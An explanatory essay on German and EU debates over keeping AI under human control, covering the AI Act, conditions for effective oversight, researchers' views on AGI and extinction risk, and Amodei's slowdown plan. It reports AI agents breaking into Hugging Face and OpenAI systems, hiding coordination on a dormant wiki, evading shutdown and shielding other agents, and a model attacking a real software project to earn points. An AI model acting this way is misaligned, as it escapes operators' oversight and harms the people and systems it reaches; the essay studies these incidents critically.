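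It is also unclear how much the AI Act can do about such a case. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that these concerned the Hugging Face break-in and a similar incident with an Anthropic model. Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", which is close to Dengel's wording.

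But the duties to report serious incidents apply once a model is on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the break-in. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Commission may soon test the question. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing its first formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

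### Whether the person in charge has any power

Dengel wants the actual decision to remain "consciously" with people. One objection is that a person can formally have the final say but no real influence. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame for a decision the system effectively made.

In the summer of 2025, researchers from 11 countries met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Saarland, to discuss whether people can supervise AI. A DFKI initiative on trustworthy AI contributed expertise. The centre's *Lässt sich KI beaufsichtigen?* (2025) warns that human supervisors can end up taking the blame for an AI's mistakes or providing only the appearance of oversight. A doctor who signs off an AI's diagnosis seems to be supervising it, but may lack the time or inclination to check it. The participants agreed that effective oversight is possible but not easy.

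What it requires is the subject of the paper by Sterz and colleagues, one of whom works at DFKI. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if four conditions hold. For a ward manager who approves the hospital's rosters, they would mean the following:

- *Causal power*: the manager can really change the roster. A "reject" button that the hospital ignores is what the paper calls a pseudo-option.
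- *Epistemic access*: the manager knows enough about the risk, and about what would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: the manager is alert and able to act on a decision, and is not approving the fortieth roster at the end of a double shift.
- *Fitting intentions*: the manager wants to reduce the risk. A bonus for low staffing costs would be a reason to choose roster A regardless.

According to the paper, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. This makes the objection more precise, because a manager who does not meet all three is not morally responsible for the roster, whatever their job description. People seem to sense this. In an experiment with a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash.

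Good AI can make oversight harder. If a system is right almost every time, the person watching it can rationally attend to something else, and this becomes a habit after a while. Sterz and colleagues discuss several countermeasures, such as training people on deliberate errors or having them form their own view before they see the AI's answer. Some obvious measures can backfire. If the ward manager has to write a report after each rejected roster, they may stop rejecting rosters.

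Dengel proposes that AI should present alternatives and uncertainties. This would help with epistemic access, and it would give people a real choice if the institution respects what they choose. It would do little about tiredness or a badly designed bonus.

The Hugging Face case shows how much depends on people being able to know what AI systems are doing. The analyst Brian Jackson pointed out that people could shut the models down. But OpenAI's alarm about unusual activity came only on 19 July, eight days after the agents had begun running commands on Hugging Face's servers. By then Hugging Face had already cut them off, and the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own research systems. One team at OpenAI had seen activity on a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what it meant. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents used a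 dormant German wiki as a message board for two months and left about 18,000 posts. The Next Web reported that outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office.

Dengel's model of a person who looks at the options and then decides suits a monthly roster, but not agents that post about ten messages a minute for five days. OpenAI now wants safeguards that work "at the speed of the AI agents themselves", which in practice means software that monitors other software. People can still set the limits and stop the system, but they will depend on that software to alert them when an agent has crossed a limit.

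## How other German AI researchers answer the same fears

About a month after Dengel's piece went online, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most powerful AI models, citing the Hugging Face break-in as one reason. The Science Media Center, which collects scientists' views for journalists, asked researchers how serious they thought the risks were. It published nine replies on 14 September 2026 in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026). The centre had also held press briefings on related questions in August 2025 and August 2026.

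Journalists and press officers chose the German AI researchers quoted here, and they often return to the same names. Holger Hoos and Kristian Kersting, who both replied in September, had sat on the panel for Science Media Center's *Fortschritte bei der Forschung zu AGI und Alignment* (2023). The sample is therefore not representative, and it shows which positions exist among researchers but not how common each one is.

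### Whether AGI or superintelligence is near

Dengel considers the singularity a long-term possibility. Hoos, a professor in Aachen, gave a similar answer about AGI at the Science Media Center's briefing in August 2025, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5. He defines AGI as AI that covers the whole range of human intelligence, including emotional intelligence, and said all existing systems were very far from it. For example, he considered GPT-5 very poor at logical reasoning compared with people.

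That example is out of date. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis and refuted the exponential time hypothesis, and both required a great deal of logical reasoning. Hoos could still say that AGI is far off, because his definition also requires emotional intelligence. But most of the scenarios people fear, including rapid self-improvement, don't depend on emotional intelligence.

Hoos also objected to using "AGI" more loosely for systems that can do many different jobs, which he would call "general-purpose AI". Even the people who train these systems usually don't know exactly what they can do, so under the looser definition it is hard to tell whether AGI already exists.

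Michael Franke, a linguist in Tübingen, said at the same briefing that he thought AGI would require deep conceptual changes. He described a small language model that researchers had trained to predict chess moves. It learned where the pieces stood and how they could legally move. A human player can learn how a newly invented piece moves from two or three examples, but such a model would need almost complete retraining. Franke named logical reasoning, causal knowledge of the world and coping with new situations as connected weaknesses. Dengel listed similar missing abilities a year later.

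GPT-6 Astra's success with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the chess example. Franke could reply that Astra's design had changed by then, which he had said would be necessary.

The third panellist, Thilo Hagendorff, leads a research group on AI safety at the University of Stuttgart. He too noticed great disappointment with GPT-5, but called it a mood swing and warned against giving in to it. Machine intelligence had clearly kept improving over the previous three or four years, he said, and the following year proved him right. In September 2026 he went further in a Deutschlandfunk radio interview, *Ohne internationale Regulierung wird es superintelligente Maschinen geben, glaubt ein KI-Forscher* (2026). As its title indicates, he believes superintelligent machines will come unless international regulation prevents them. He and Dengel could agree on the date, but Dengel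 treats the singularity only as something that may happen one day.

Views have also varied within DFKI. In 2015 its head, Wolfgang Wahlster, called it science fiction to claim that AI could become independent and threaten humanity. He saw no fundamental problem of an emerging superintelligence. He argued that machines learned in a fundamentally different way from people and had not even reached preschool level in everyday intelligence. This was a reasonable description of the systems of 2015, most of which were good at one thing. It is a weak argument about later systems, because a machine may not need to learn as people do to outperform them.

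Antonio Krüger, who later headed DFKI, was more worried about Germany falling behind. In autumn 2025 he told the broadcaster ZDF that the United States was far ahead in AI but that Germany could still catch up. He estimated that Europe's window for AI infrastructure would close in a year to a year and a half, between autumn 2026 and spring 2027 (Universität des Saarlandes, 2025). DFKI's spokesman, Reinhard Karger, wrote in the guest article on DFKI's website that some scientists doubt more data will give AI common sense or flexible models of the world.

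Hans Uszkoreit, a computational linguist who was a scientific director at DFKI for many years, joined a discussion of superintelligence on the late-night ZDF talk show *Markus Lanz* on 20 October 2026. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* (2026) reported an argument about the risks between Uszkoreit, the medical ethicist Alena Buyx and the commentator Sascha Lobo. Uszkoreit described how rapidly AI was developing, and Lanz responded with an urgent warning about the consequences, according to Express' *Als Expertin über „relativ katastrophale Untergangsszenarien“ durch die KI spricht* (2026).

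### What a loss of control would look like

Dengel wants rules that secure human control, but he does not describe how people might lose it. Hagendorff does so in his September statement, where he says that people lose control gradually and without noticing. They hand decisions to systems that act online with tools, and they no longer check each result. Eventually they have neither the time nor the technical means to take the decisions back. He considers a sudden, large takeover unlikely and a chain of small incidents likely, with people giving up a little more control each time while the alignment problem remains unsolved.

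Suppose an agent at a software company proposes 50 changes to the code each day, and an engineer reads them all. A year later the agent proposes 1,000 a day, but the engineer still reads 50, or one in twenty. If one change a day is harmful, the engineer now catches about one every three weeks. After the first serious failure, the company adds a second agent to check the first. This may well be the best available fix, but it also means that the staff understand less of what their software does, even though nobody at the company has decided to give up control.

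Hagendorff supports his view with experiments in which agents got around shutdown commands, protected other agents from being shut down and pursued goals beyond their assignments. He says the damage stays small while such systems have little reach, but grows as they get more autonomy and access. He regards the Hugging Face break-in as part of this pattern.

Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group on AI safety and efficiency in Tübingen, offered an explanation for such behaviour at the briefing recorded in Science Media Center's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026). He said companies had made much more use of reinforcement learning in the previous two years. In this method, a model works through many tasks and is rewarded for solving them. This makes models very good at solving problems, but it can also leave them more strongly driven to solve a problem than to consider what is allowed.

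Geiping explained alignment with the example of a model told to solve a task without going online. An aligned model understands what the person wants, while a badly aligned one may find a way online that nobody has blocked and treat it as permitted. Companies also try to control models from outside, with software that screens requests and answers and with monitors that read a model's reasoning. Geiping added that people disagree about values, so there is no single set to align a model with.

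He also mentioned logs from Britain's AI Security Institute in which a model thought it was probably in a simulation, then noticed that its surroundings looked like the real internet. It hesitated, but carried on because it could earn points. This was probably the July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that the attack rate did not fall when it later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. It therefore seems unlikely that the model attacked only because it thought nobody real would be affected.

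Kersting, a professor in Darmstadt, was calmer at the same briefing and wanted neither euphoria nor alarmism. He granted that language models could do considerable harm and that people have to be careful when they take themselves out of the control loop. But he thought "breaking out" was too human a term, because the systems may not be aware that anyone has locked them in. He added that in many of these incidents the safeguards had been greatly reduced.

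His point about the lowered safeguards is a better reason for calm than his point about language. An incident in a test with weak protection may be little evidence of how a product with strong protection would behave. The point about language matters less because people have lost control of a system if they cannot stop it, whether or not it is aware of what it is doing.

Anne Lauscher, who holds a professorship for trustworthy AI in Hamburg, argued that today's higher risk comes from the combination of what models can do and how people use them. A few years ago, she said, nobody could have imagined giving a language model internet access and thousands of tools. People do so now because the models have become capable enough to use them. Kersting asked whether anyone had measured a higher risk. He said he heard a lot about risks and then saw that the world went on.

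The main disagreement among these researchers is over what the incidents mean. Hagendorff and Kersting both think that AI can do serious harm and accept that the incidents happened. If companies restore strong safeguards whenever agents do real work, a break-in during a test is a laboratory accident. But companies have reasons to lower safeguards in ordinary use, since an agent gets more done when it is allowed to open more files and ask fewer questions. Hagendorff warns about this kind of decision, so the fact that people had turned the safeguards down does not refute him. Kersting's question about measurement is still fair, because a list of alarming incidents does not show how often agents behave well.

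Dengel is closer to Kersting in tone, but one of his arguments resembles Hagendorff's. He describes an agent that makes excellent local decisions and still harms society. As in Hagendorff's argument, the harm happens gradually, without a takeover. But Dengel worries about the goals people give such an agent, and he does not treat present agents as the start of a loss of control.

In his interview, Wahlster made an earlier version of Dengel's demand that people decide. He wanted AI systems to explain their recommendations in terms the responsible person could understand. In his example, an operator at a nuclear power station who did not understand an AI system's explanation at all should not carry out the emergency shutdown it recommended. The example is odd, because missing a necessary shutdown could be far worse than losing money on a needless one. But Wahlster was already concerned that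 people may not immediately notice when AI software behaves abnormally, because it is so complex. He warned that this made cyberattacks on AI systems especially dangerous.

### Whether extinction risk can have a number

Dengel's piece contains no probability of extinction. The Science Media Center asked its experts about the claim that AI has a ten percent chance of wiping out humanity. Hagendorff called such figures false precision, because there is no method for arriving at ten percent and no data to base it on.

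An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire because many similar houses have burned down, but there are no comparable data on civilisations that built superintelligence. People do make useful forecasts of unique events such as elections, but forecasters earn trust through a long record on questions that have been settled. No one has such a record on human extinction, so an estimate such as "ten percent" mostly reflects how worried the speaker is.

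A rough estimate can still be enough for some decisions. Ten percent is a hundred times as much as 0.1%, but few people would board an aircraft with either chance of crashing. So a government that cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth could still have good reason to require safety tests. It would need a much better estimate to decide how much economic growth or medical progress to give up for safety. Hagendorff himself makes rough judgements of this kind when he calls a sudden takeover unlikely and a chain of incidents likely.

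Besides Hagendorff, Geiping, Hoos and Kersting, the AI researchers who replied in September included Philipp Hennig of Tübingen and Björn Ommer of Munich. According to the centre's summary of the replies, the risks of AI are real but hardly quantifiable. Kersting had made a related point in August, when he said that the evidence on both the harm and the benefits of AI to society was still at an early stage. This uncertainty is also a reason to doubt very reassuring answers. Wahlster's phrase "science fiction" implied a probability close to zero, but he had no more data on superintelligence than the people he was criticising.

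Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told the American broadcaster NBC that AI could trigger events in which up to a billion people die. On *Markus Lanz*, Lobo said that he had struggled to suppress the urge to gag (Ewald, 2026, *Bei „Markus Lanz“ wird klar, warum die KI-Giganten gerade nach Vater Staat*). Gates's figure describes how large a disaster could be, not how likely it is. A billion deaths would also fall short of extinction, and someone could accept that such an event is possible and still think it very unlikely.

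### Whether development should slow down

Dengel's piece takes no position on a slowdown. Amodei's proposal, as the Science Media Center summarised it, has three parts:

- Outside teams would get largely unrestricted access to the ways in which the leading American AI companies develop, test, secure and monitor their models.
- Democratic states would agree on common rules, perhaps voluntary at first, with laws and treaties to follow.
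- Countries would coordinate the pace of development worldwide. They would agree on banned uses, such as developing weapons, and on methods of testing, and might halt development if risks appeared. Amodei also suggested restraint on recursive self-improvement.

He expects that autocratic states may refuse to take part. To keep them from gaining a monopoly on powerful AI, he suggests measures such as export controls on AI chips. OpenAI and Google agreed with him on many points.

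Hagendorff thinks the direction is right but doubts that the plan will work. Amodei makes the plan conditional on the United States extending its lead over China, and Hagendorff says that a national arms race fits poorly with a coordinated slowdown. China would have little reason to accept a pause meant partly to keep it behind. Hagendorff also says that safety tests take time, and that development is now too fast for them to keep up, even with a delay.

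One of Amodei's own examples shows how much testing a slowdown would have to allow time for. He imagines a model that can break out of the usual test environments. Its developer would need a certificate that the model is aligned well enough that it very probably will not do so. If inspectors test it 3,000 times and it never tries to escape, they can be about 95% confident that it tries in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. At a million tasks a day, that still allows for almost a thousand attempts a day. Lowering the limit to one attempt a day would take about three million tests without an escape attempt. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful if, like the one Geiping described, it reasons about whether its surroundings are real.

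The tests also require trained people. Hagendorff says that Germany has no professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense, and that hardly any German institution trains people who could examine models independently. There are related posts, such as Lauscher's professorship and Geiping's research group. Hagendorff's own field would benefit from new professorships, but the shortage he describes is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, because access to a company's models is of little use to inspectors who don't know what to look for.

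German-speaking researchers had mixed reactions, according to heise online's *Debatte über KI-Pause* (2026). Its headline quotes the complaint that every large canteen kitchen in Germany has stricter controls. The Science Media Center's summary of its nine replies was fairly favourable to Amodei. The researchers saw sensible approaches in his proposals but said they needed more detail and scrutiny and should involve existing regulatory structures. In Europe, those structures include the EU AI Act, on which Dengel also relies.

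Several of the experts share Dengel's distrust of the companies' motives. The experts Lagozinski (2026) consulted for *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz*, in the newspaper *taz*, did not believe that the companies were calling for a slowdown out of altruism. The Science Media Center noted that warning of dangers may also protect the companies if something goes wrong later. Kersting had mentioned the planned stock market listings in August, though he did not want to suggest that money was behind every statement.

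Daniela Gerd tom Markotten, who heads the Hasso Plattner Institute for digital engineering in Potsdam, called on the companies to open their closed systems, the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* reported. Opening a system can mean letting outsiders inspect it, which is close to Amodei's first step, or publishing the model for anyone to download. Publishing it would help researchers who don't want to depend on a company's permission, but nobody could recall the model if it proved dangerous.

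A slowdown could also affect Krüger's hope that Germany will catch up. German companies would have more time if the leading American companies alone slowed down, but rules that applied to everyone might preserve the American lead. Christoph Schell, the head of the robot maker KUKA, complained on *Markus Lanz* that Germans talk much less about progress than about how to regulate it.

In August 2025 Hagendorff said that OpenAI and Anthropic were far ahead of others in their efforts to make models safe, although he had got GPT-5 to give out dangerous information. He thought that xAI and DeepSeek offered capable systems with a fraction of the safety. If that is still true, a voluntary slowdown by OpenAI and Anthropic alone would give an advantage to companies whose models are less safe.
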